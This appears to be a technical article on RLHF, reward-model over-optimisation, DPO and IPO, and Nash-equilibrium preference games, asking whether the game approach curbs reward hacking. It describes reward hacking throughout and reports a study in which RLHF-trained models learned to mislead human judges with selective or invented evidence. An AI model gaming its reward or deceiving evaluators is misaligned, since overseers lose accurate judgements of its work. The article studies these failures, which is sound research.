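# RLHF as a two-player win-rate game, and whether the game reduces reward hacking

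## What is reward hacking in training from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method prominent in 2022. RLHF's best-known weakness is reward hacking, in which the language model learns to produce answers that score well because of errors in the scoring, whether or not they are good. Some researchers have proposed replacing the score with a game in which two models compete to win more of the comparisons between their answers, partly because they hope it will be harder to exploit.

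### The standard pipeline

Developers start with a model that has already learned to imitate human-written example answers. Imitation has limits because good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or safety, people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers therefore collect comparisons next, in which an annotator sees a prompt x and two responses and picks one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source.

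Developers then fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives a response y to the prompt x a single score. It is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a number. Nobody observes the "true" score of an answer, only who won, so the fit needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

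P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that people prefer y to y′, and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a coin toss, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting the reward model means minimising the loss

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))]

where the average E runs over the recorded comparisons, with y the winner and y′ the loser. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the choices that people actually made. Only differences between scores enter it. Add ten points to every response to a prompt and no prediction changes.

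The last step is reinforcement learning. Write π for the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and μ for the reference policy, the fixed model from which this stage starts. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ μ)

with prompts x from a training set and responses y from π itself. The second term is a penalty for leaving the starting point. KL(π ‖ μ), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over π's own responses of log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that μ would rarely give; the weight τ sets the price. The ideal solution is known exactly:

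π(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

In words, the probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the reference policy multiplied by the exponential of its score divided by τ. In practice, developers approximate this with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in many small steps. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and an unconstrained policy may produce responses that the reward model scores incorrectly.

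### Over-optimisation and its classic measurement

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes reward hacking as exploiting loopholes in a reward to score highly while producing undesired outcomes. The problem is older than language models. In a well-known case from 2016, cited in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a program playing a racing game scored highly without completing the course. In RLHF, the reward comes from a learned model, so the loopholes are that model's errors.

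Over-optimisation is a narrower term than reward hacking and refers to the stage of training at which the learned score still rises while true quality falls. A policy can exploit errors in the learned score before that stage, while real improvement still outweighs the damage. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the mechanism to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the harder one selects for a high score, the more one selects responses whose score is too high.

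Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the classic measurement of reward hacking in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality through a whole training run would take an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

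The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of KL(π ‖ μ), and R for the gain in gold score, two simple curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors reduce the gain as d grows. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size hardly beat chance.

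Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the initial policy, runs with the KL penalty had no better gold score than runs without it. The penalty just made the policy stop moving away sooner, an effect that ending the run early would also have. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The gold model gives each response a single score, which the experiment treats as correct by definition. Every drop in that score therefore comes from the proxies' failure to learn it accurately. Real annotators can also make errors, which this design leaves out.

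### When a proxy reward fails

Later theory shows that optimising a wrong reward need not make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Such a proxy scores every response wrongly but still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm. For best-of-n and some related methods, Khalaf and colleagues prove that true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover.

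Which errors in the reward matter depends on the policy that training starts from. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) worked out which responses gain probability as a policy follows the gradient of its reward. A wrong score on a response that the starting policy almost never gives has little effect. Some errors even help. If a mediocre response is common at the start, scoring it too low can keep the policy from settling on it. The usual test of a reward model, the share of comparisons it ranks correctly, counts all these errors equally. However, the proofs cover only simplified policies with one prompt, and the guarantee about rare responses weakens exponentially as training goes on, so it offers less assurance in long runs, where over-optimisation shows up.

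*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) quantifies the effect of the proxy's errors. Let N be the proxy's score for a response minus its true score. At the exact optimum, training on the proxy instead of the true score multiplies the response's weight by exp(N/τ), before rescaling so that probabilities sum to one. If the proxy overrates a response by one point, this factor is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. Averaging several reward models cancels their independent errors but leaves the ones they share. A perfect Bradley-Terry fit doesn't guarantee a small N either, because comparisons record which response won but not by how much. *Catastrophic Goodhart* had already shown that the KL penalty does not prevent failure if extreme errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution).

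According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. The intuition is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many random draws beats the average by an amount that grows very slowly with the number of draws. A safe KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They repeated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely tracked √log M, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. Plain log M fitted almost as well in several settings, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, without policy training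 or human judges.

### Three sources of error

So far we have taken the error as given. Its source matters more for choosing a remedy, and there are three quite different sources.

A single score for each answer may not be able to represent the annotators' preferences. Suppose three annotators rank answers A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning each comparison, and more data of the same kind will not change that. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that a single person's choices can cycle too, when different attributes decide different comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model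 preferences* (2026) argues similarly that cycles in language models' choices can come from a mixture of orderings that are each coherent.

A model that takes both responses as input together can represent such cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) compared one with Bradley-Terry reward models on cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and found that it captured them better. But the test sets contained cycles by design, so the results show what each type of model can represent and provide little evidence of how often real preferences are cyclic.

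The reward model may also be wrong where data are thin. Length is the standard example. Longer answers win more often in preference data, often for good reason, since they may contain more. But the pairs usually come from the starting model, so they include few answers padded far beyond its usual length, and little corrects a reward model that has learned "longer is better". Policy training then pushes responses toward that kind of padding. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, call the result length inflation, in which responses grow longer without a proportional gain in quality. When they trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with a reward scaled down for longer responses, it kept the reward gains of ordinary training while using significantly fewer tokens (word pieces).

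The Chinese developer MiniMax had the same problem with reward models that favoured longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Its report *MiniMax-M1* (2025) says that fixes made before training often failed once training began, so the company monitored length during the run and recalibrated the reward model when the bias reappeared. Reward models rely on several superficial features, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one, such as length, shifts optimisation pressure to the others. It also cites work in which correcting for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

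Finally, the people who compare answers may be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and the correct answers were known in advance. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the questions and by 14 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. When the question-answering model was trained with a reward model built for that task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

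The programming half is a little less natural, because its reward was two simple tests that the researchers chose to imitate how their judges checked code. The question-answering half used ordinary reward models learned from human judgements and also showed the effect. Even a perfect model of what these hurried judges preferred would have rewarded persuasive errors. Collecting more comparisons from the same judges would not have fixed this, nor would using a model that could represent cyclic preferences.

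### Methods without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), inverts the exact solution given earlier to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy, as τ log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. Substituting this expression for r in the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the policy alone. DPO still over-optimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy, though the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Runs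 with a loose KL constraint were often at their best after a quarter of the data. A toy case with three possible responses shows how over-optimisation can arise. The data contain two contradictory comparisons, where y₁ is preferred to y₂ in one and y₂ to y₁ in the other. The DPO loss is at its minimum when the policy splits its probability evenly between y₁ and y₂, but also when it puts all its probability on y₃, which nobody has judged.

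## How does preference training become a game between two policies?

Reward models and DPO both assume that every response has a score. The game instead requires only the probability that people prefer one response to another. Its solution is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

### Comparisons in place of scores

A preference model takes a prompt x and two responses and returns P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest one way to build it, which is to prompt a language model to choose between two answers and then train it further on human comparisons. The probabilities have to satisfy one rule:

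P(y ≻ y′ | x) + P(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1

A response compared with itself therefore wins half the time. A network that reads the two responses in sequence can break the rule, for instance by favouring whichever comes first, but averaging its predictions over both orders fixes the problem.

Every Bradley-Terry reward model satisfies the rule, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. The rule also allows preferences that no reward model can express, such as the three annotators' cycle over A, B and C. Here each entry is the probability that the response on the left beats the one at the top:

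| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

### The win rate

Training has to compare policies as well as single responses. The win rate of π against π′ is the average of P over prompts and over both policies' responses:

P(π ≻ π′) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

For a single prompt, write the table as a matrix P and each policy as a column of probabilities. The win rate is then

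πᵀPπ′ = Σᵢ Σⱼ π(yᵢ) P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) π′(yⱼ)

A policy that answers A three times in four and B otherwise wins 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12 of the time against one that always answers C. When the opponent π′ is fixed, the win rate is an average weighted by π's probabilities, so it is linear in π. It is also linear in π′ when π is fixed, which makes it bilinear. This holds for any preference model, because it follows from how averages work. But bilinearity applies to the probabilities of whole responses, which depend on a neural network's parameters in a far more complicated way. A real language model has too many possible responses for anyone to write out the matrix, so developers estimate win rates from sampled pairs.

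Because of this linearity, some single response always does at least as well against a fixed opponent as any mixture. The best response to "always A" is "always C", the best response to "always C" is "always B", and the best response to "always B" is "always A". So training against one fixed opponent can produce a policy that beats this opponent but loses badly to others. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the limitation of IPO, a relative of DPO that maximises the win rate against a distribution of responses chosen in advance.

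### The equilibrium

The preference game makes the opponent a second player. One player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π′), and the other picks π′ and receives the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The objective is to find

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

The inner minimum is π's win rate against the rival that does best against it, and the outer maximum selects the policy for which this win rate is highest.

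To see how good the worst case can be, we subtract 1/2 from every entry of P and call the result M. Its entries are margins, so a 2/3 chance of winning becomes +1/6 and a 1/3 chance becomes −1/6. The rule for P implies that Mᵀ = −M, so M is antisymmetric, or skew-symmetric. The payoff πᵀMπ′ is π's win rate minus 1/2. One player's gain is the other's loss, and both have the same options, so this is a symmetric zero-sum game.

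Any policy draws with itself, so πᵀMπ = 0. If the first player commits first, the second can copy its policy and hold the payoff to zero, so the max-min value is at most zero. If the second player commits first, the first can do the copying, so the min-max value is at least zero. The two values are equal by John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which applies because the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so both are zero.

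Some policy π* therefore satisfies π*ᵀMπ′ ≥ 0 for every π′. Swapping the players flips the sign, giving π′ᵀMπ* ≤ 0, so no rival wins more than half its comparisons with π*. If both players use π*, neither can gain by switching alone. This makes the pair a Nash equilibrium, and π* is called a Nash policy. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion by another route in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They rescale preferences to 2P − 1 and prove that exchanging the two players' strategies in any equilibrium gives another equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, pairing strategies from different equilibria also gives an equilibrium, so both players can use the same strategy. Developers can therefore train one model against itself instead of two models against each other.

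The result requires randomness. In the A, B, C cycle, a policy that always gives the same answer has a worst-case win rate of 1/3, because each answer loses to another two times in three. Choosing each answer a third of the time raises the worst case to 1/2. A deployed model that always outputs its most probable response would lose this guarantee.

The theorem also requires that any mixture of allowed policies is itself allowed. Swamy and colleagues assume this about their policies. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) meets the requirement by letting the learner pick a policy at random from a fixed collection. A neural network of limited size may be unable to represent the mixture that the theorem guarantees.

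A policy that can choose its responses to each prompt independently can solve each prompt's game separately, which guarantees that it wins at least half the time on every prompt. If the available policies are more limited, the guarantee covers only the average over prompts, so a Nash policy can lose on some kinds of question if it wins enough on others.

Cai and colleagues describe the resulting idea of alignment as non-domination. A policy counts as aligned if no competitor beats it, regardless of whether it maximises some hidden utility. But the proof holds for any P used to fill the matrix. If P is a learned model, the Nash policy is unbeaten according to that model, but a rival may still beat it when people judge the responses.

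### When the game and the reward agree

Voting theorists call a response that beats every other a Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues note that when one exists, the equilibrium puts all its probability on it. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest score is always a Condorcet winner, barring ties. So if Bradley-Terry is correct and the policy is unrestricted, playing the game and maximising the reward lead to the same response.

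Restrictions on the policy can separate them even then, as Munos and colleagues show. Give three responses the scores 0, log 9 ≈ 2.20 and log 2 ≈ 0.69, and require the policy to choose y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. It can still put any amount on y₃. A policy that uses only y₁ and y₂ has an average score of 2.20/3 ≈ 0.73, which is higher than the 0.69 from always choosing y₃. Yet y₃ beats y₁ with probability 2/3 and y₂ with probability 2/11, so its win rate against the mixture is

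2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99 ≈ 50.5%

The mixture has the higher average reward, but y₃ has the higher win rate. Raising a response's score can raise the average without limit, but it stops raising the win rate once the response is certain to win. A KL penalty is a softer restriction on the policy, and Munos and colleagues point out that it can have the same effect.

### Three groups with different preferences

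The contrast is sharper when preferences form a cycle. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of people judge three responses. Group 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, group 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and group 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. Each group is indifferent on the other two pairs, choosing either response half the time. Group 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and groups 2 and 3 each make up 1/3 + ε/2, where ε is a small positive or negative number.

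When y₂ meets y₁, group 1 contributes its whole share, 1/3 − ε. The other two groups together make up 2/3 + ε and split evenly, adding 1/3 + ε/2. The total is 2/3 − ε/2, and the same sum for the other pairs gives

- P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = 2/3 − ε/2
- P(y₁ ≻ y₃) = 2/3 + ε/4
- P(y₃ ≻ y₂) = 2/3 + ε/4

This is a cycle, and at ε = 0 it is the A, B, C table again with different labels. The Nash policy has to tie with each response. To tie with y₃, its gains from playing y₁ must cancel its losses from playing y₂. Those two margins are equal, both 1/6 + ε/4, so π(y₁) = π(y₂). To tie with y₁, its gains from playing y₂ must cancel its losses from playing y₃:

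π(y₂)(1/6 − ε/2) = π(y₃)(1/6 + ε/4)

Since the three probabilities sum to one, the solution is 1/3 + ε/2 for both y₁ and y₂, and 1/3 − ε for y₃.

Munos and colleagues show that the best Bradley-Terry fit gives each response an average win rate, against the responses in the data, equal to its true average. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank responses by their true average win rates. If the data contain all three responses equally often, these averages are 1/2 + ε/4 for y₁, 1/2 − ε/4 for y₂ and 1/2 for y₃. The reward maximiser therefore always answers y₁ when ε is positive and y₂ when ε is negative, however close ε is to zero.

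| | ε = −1/30 | ε = 0 | ε = 1/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of groups 1, 2, 3 | 36.7%, 31.7%, 31.7% | 33.3% each | 30%, 35%, 35% |
| y₂ beats y₁ | 68.3% | 66.7% | 65% |
| y₁ beats y₃ | 65.8% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| y₃ beats y₂ | 65.8% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| Nash policy for y₁, y₂, y₃ | 31.7%, 31.7%, 36.7% | 33.3% each | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| Reward maximiser | always y₂ | three-way tie | always y₁ |

Swamy and colleagues found the same contrast in a small experiment. They simulated three groups whose preferences over three options were each consistent but became cyclic when combined. Across different group sizes, their self-play method came very close to the exact equilibrium. Training on a continually updated reward model typically ended with a policy that chose a single option.

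The reward maximiser also depends on how often each response appears in the data. Suppose ε is still 1/30, but y₁ makes up half of the responses and y₂ and y₃ a quarter each. The average win rate of y₂ is now 53.1%, against 50.6% for y₁ and 45.6% for y₃, so the reward maximiser switches to y₂ even though the preferences haven't changed. Adding an exact copy of y₁ to the list of responses would have the same effect. Dudík and colleagues consider immunity to such copies crucial, because a large collection of policies may contain many duplicates. The equilibrium is immune, since the copies share the probability that y₁ had before. A perfect preference model is also unaffected by how often each pair appears in the data, though Munos and colleagues acknowledge that one learned from limited data will be less accurate on rare pairs.

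Munos and colleagues argue that the near-even Nash policy reflects the population's diversity better than a policy that always gives one answer, and that it is less sensitive to small changes in who is asked. The example makes both arguments look stronger than they are.

The sudden jump comes from maximising the reward with no KL penalty. At ε = 1/30, the fitted scores of y₁, y₃ and y₂ are only about 0.03 apart. With an even reference policy and a penalty weight of τ = 0.1, ordinary RLHF would choose them 45%, 32% and 23% of the time. It comes close to the jump only when the penalty is much weaker, choosing y₁ 96% of the time at τ = 0.01.

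The Nash policy can also change abruptly. If there are only two responses and 51% of people prefer the first, that response is a Condorcet winner and the Nash policy always gives it. If only 49% prefer it, the policy always gives the other. Swamy and colleagues object to reward models because, when raters are evenly split between two options, a tiny error in the scores can leave half of them unsatisfied. An equally small error in a preference model can do the same. The policy changes smoothly in the three-group example only because the preferences there form a cycle.

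The Nash probabilities also don't follow the sizes of the groups. As ε goes from −1/30 to 1/30, group 3 grows from 31.7% to 35% of the population, but the Nash probability of y₃, the response it favors, falls from 36.7% to 30%. That probability depends on the margin by which y₂ beats y₁, which shrinks as group 1 does. The equilibrium is the mixture that no rival policy can beat, but this doesn't establish that it is a fair way to settle disagreements.

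### Where the idea came from

Voting theorists had this solution long before anyone applied it to language models. Elections can produce the same kind of cycle, where no candidate beats all the others, and choosing the winner by a weighted lottery avoids the problem. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Kreweras first considered these lotteries, now called maximal lotteries, in 1965, and Fishburn later proposed them independently and studied them in more detail. In *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984), Fishburn used votes on pairs of alternatives to construct a lottery that society likes at least as much as any other, then drew the winner from it. The procedure always picks a majority winner when there is one, and it never picks a Pareto dominated alternative, meaning one where another alternative is at least as good for everyone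 and better for someone.

Kreweras's version was majoritarian, as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) notes. It depended only on which alternative won each pairing, whereas the win-rate game used for language models also takes the margin into account. For the three groups above, Kreweras's version would give every response a probability of exactly 1/3 for any small ε. Fishburn's framework covers both versions.

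The idea entered machine learning through dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. Dudík and colleagues had web search in mind, where an engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and infer from a user's behaviour which ranking that user prefers, but gets no reliable absolute grade for either. Most earlier methods assumed that a Condorcet winner existed. Dudík and colleagues instead used what they called a von Neumann winner, a randomised choice that beats or ties with every option. They also extended this concept from single actions to policies that respond to context, such as the user's query, by treating each policy as one option in a very large matrix.

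Munos and colleagues applied the equilibrium to language models and tested it on text summarisation. At about the same time, Swamy and colleagues developed a closely related approach and tested it on simulated robots. They called the solution a minimax winner, an older term from voting theory. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane under cyclic preferences, where any final position lost to positions a little further round the circle, so no single destination could be best. During training, the robot's final positions traced out full circles, which approximated the equilibrium on average, although the policy favoured a particular direction at any one time.

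### Preference models with a bilinear form

Some papers use the word "bilinear" for something else, an assumption about P itself. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each response by a list of d numerical features, φ(x, y), and assume that

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = g(φ(x, y)ᵀ Θ φ(x, y′))

The function g turns any number into a probability and satisfies g(z) + g(−z) = 1. The logistic function σ is one choice. The d × d matrix Θ is unknown and satisfies Θᵀ = −Θ. Swapping the two responses therefore flips the sign inside g, so the two probabilities sum to one, and the earlier argument for an equilibrium at a win rate of 1/2 applies unchanged.

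With two features per response, this form can express either a ranking by score or a cycle. Let Θ have 0 on its diagonal, s in the upper right corner and −s in the lower left. If the features of a response are its score r and the constant 1, and s = 1, the expression inside g is r(y) − r(y′), and with g = σ this is the Bradley-Terry model. If the features are instead the coordinates of a point on the unit circle, the expression is s times the sine of the angle from y to y′. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle, and with g = σ and s = 0.8 they have the two-thirds win rates of the A, B, C table. Larger matrices can combine several such patterns.

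The assumption greatly reduces how much a learner has to estimate. A thousand responses to one prompt form 499,500 pairs, each with its own probability, but with ten features Θ has only 45 independent entries, which apply to every prompt. Lee and colleagues also limit the rank of Θ, which in effect limits how many of these two-dimensional patterns it can combine. They use this structure to prove how quickly a learner can approach the equilibrium. Their proofs assume that the features are known and that the true preferences have this form. If people's preferences depend on something the features leave out, the fitted model will be wrong about some pairs no matter how many comparisons it learns from. The win rate, by contrast, is bilinear in the two policies whatever form P takes.

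## Why might the game resist reward hacking, and does the argument hold?

A Nash policy is unbeaten according to the preference model that supplies the win rates, even if that model is faulty. Munos and colleagues nevertheless mention the potential to avoid reward hacking as an advantage of optimising preferences directly instead of a learned score. They don't develop the point, but their paper and related work give four reasons to think the game might resist reward hacking. A preference model can represent cycles, it should depend less on which policy wrote the training responses, a win rate can't exceed 1, and the opponent improves along with the policy. Each reason addresses a real weakness of reward maximisation, but all four protections can fail if the preference model overrates an exploit.

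### Cyclic preferences

Every reward model makes errors on cyclic preferences. A preference model with enough data avoids these errors, so policy training can't exploit them, and the game does prevent this source of reward hacking.

It doesn't address the other two sources, misled judges and thin data. Where data are thin, the flexibility that lets a preference model represent cycles also gives it more ways to be wrong. A reward model that scores A above B and B above C has to predict that A beats C, even if nobody ever compared those two, whereas a preference model can predict anything for that pair. It may well still generalise sensibly, because neural networks don't learn each pair separately, but the form of the model doesn't guarantee this.

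Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, treat reward models and preference models alike, because both are unreliable on responses unlike their training data and a policy can exploit either. Exploiting a preference model is called preference hacking. Their remedy, pessimism, is to judge a policy by the least favorable preferences still consistent with the data.

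### Dependence on the training data

In the three-group example, changing how often each response appeared in the data changed the reward maximiser's choice. Munos and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores depend on these frequencies whenever the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Whatever policy generated the data, some other policy that produces the same responses in different proportions would have led to different scores.

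This matters most when developers train in rounds, collecting new comparisons from each new policy. Munos and colleagues argue that developers must then completely relearn the reward model, because the responses it was fitted to no longer resemble those the policy produces. With a preference model, developers could keep the model and add the new comparisons.

But a preference model learned from limited data is less accurate on rare pairs of responses. Reward hacking often involves responses that are rare in the data, where the game's advantage is weakest.

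Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, worked out how much data quality still matters once the game replaces the reward. Their method draws many responses from a starting model, uses an imperfect preference model to fill in the table of win rates, and solves the table for its equilibrium. They then measure how vulnerable the resulting policy is under people's true preferences. Their measure, the duality gap, is 0 if no rival truly beats the policy more than half the time and 1 if some rival always beats it. Given enough samples, they prove that

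duality gap ≤ 3 · ε · C

Here ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the starting model. The coverage term C is the largest factor by which any policy could raise the probability of a response above its probability under the starting model. It equals 1 divided by the probability of the starting model's rarest response. If that probability is one in a thousand, C is 1,000, and the bound guarantees nothing unless ε is below 1/3000. A real language model has responses far rarer than one in a thousand, so its C is far larger.

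Hosseini and colleagues also construct problems in which the gap is proportional to ε · C, so a better proof could not remove this dependence in general. These are worst cases, and the gap may be much smaller on ordinary prompts. But they rule out any general guarantee that solving for an equilibrium compensates for a preference model's errors on rare responses.

### A bounded payoff

A reward has no upper limit, so a policy can always gain by finding a response with an even higher score. A win rate stops at 1. To see what difference this makes, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, wrote RLHF and its alternatives as versions of a single objective:

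E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ μ)

The response y comes from the policy π, and y′ comes from a fixed source, which we can take to be the reference policy μ. The function Ψ (psi) converts a probability of winning into a payoff. It can be any function that never falls as the probability rises. The best policy has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, with the average payoff in place of the reward:

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] / τ)

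Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, and the constant doesn't change which policy is best. The objective is then the same as that of RLHF and DPO.

A log-odds payoff puts a high value on near-certain wins. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the payoff, and so does raising it from 99% to about 99.3%. As the chance approaches 100%, the payoff grows without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show how this can overwhelm the KL penalty. If μ gives two responses equally often and people always prefer the first, the first has infinite log-odds of winning, so the best policy always gives it, however large τ is.

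A small sample of people will often agree unanimously on which response is better, even though the wider population rarely does. If 80% of people prefer the first of two responses and three people compare the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose the first. If they do, an exact fit to their comparisons would assign a 100% probability to that preference.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the probability itself as the payoff, Ψ(q) = q. In the same example, the first response has an average win rate of 3/4 against μ, because half the time it is compared with a copy of itself, and the second has 1/4. The penalty weight τ now affects the best policy again. That policy gives the first response with probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 51% at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1.

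IPO can learn directly from recorded comparisons, as DPO does. For a comparison with winner y_w and loser y_l, let

h = log(π(y_w) / μ(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / μ(y_l))

This measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the winner, relative to the loser. The two losses are

- DPO: −log σ(τh)
- IPO: (h − 1/(2τ))²

The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, so training on a comparison that no other comparison contradicts raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's without limit. The IPO loss is smallest at h = 1/(2τ) and rises beyond it. One small test used three responses and compared each pair once, with results consistent with a single ranking. DPO learned to always give the top response at every penalty weight tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

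Because the win rate is bounded, it protects against scores that are far too high. If a reward model wrongly scores an exploit ten points above an ordinary response, the exploit's win rate against that response is 99.995%. A good response that scores five points above the ordinary one has a win rate of 99.3%. The exploit's extra five points therefore add less than one percentage point to its win rate, whereas in ordinary RLHF they would count in full.

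But this protection has limits. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves point out that standard RLHF suffers less than DPO from infinite log-odds, because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. The protection also relies on the KL penalty, without which the best policy always picks the response with the highest average payoff, however small its lead. And the protection doesn't come from the game, since IPO has a bounded payoff but no second player.

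A bounded payoff also cannot make up for missing data. In another example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the policy can give three responses, but the comparisons involve only y₁ and y₂. The IPO loss then fixes the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂) but not the probability of y₃, so a policy could give y₃ 99% of the time and still minimise the loss. DPO has the same problem. IPO also over-optimised in the Reddit summarisation experiments described earlier.

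### An opponent that improves

IPO trains a policy to beat a fixed set of responses. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that the game was partly meant to address this. Its equilibrium may be more robust because it doesn't depend on which responses are in the data.

A prompt might have three possible responses: a good one (G), a mediocre one (M), and an exploit (H), such as an answer padded to look thorough. The starting model always gives M. Under a learned preference model, H beats M 90% of the time, G beats M 80% of the time, and G beats H 70% of the time. Training against the fixed starting model selects H, which has the highest win rate against M. In the game, a rival that plays G would beat this policy 70% of the time. G beats both alternatives more than half the time, so the only Nash policy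 always gives G.

Here the game does prevent reward hacking. The exploit worked only because the opposition was weak, and it failed against a stronger opponent. But this required the preference model to be right about G and H.

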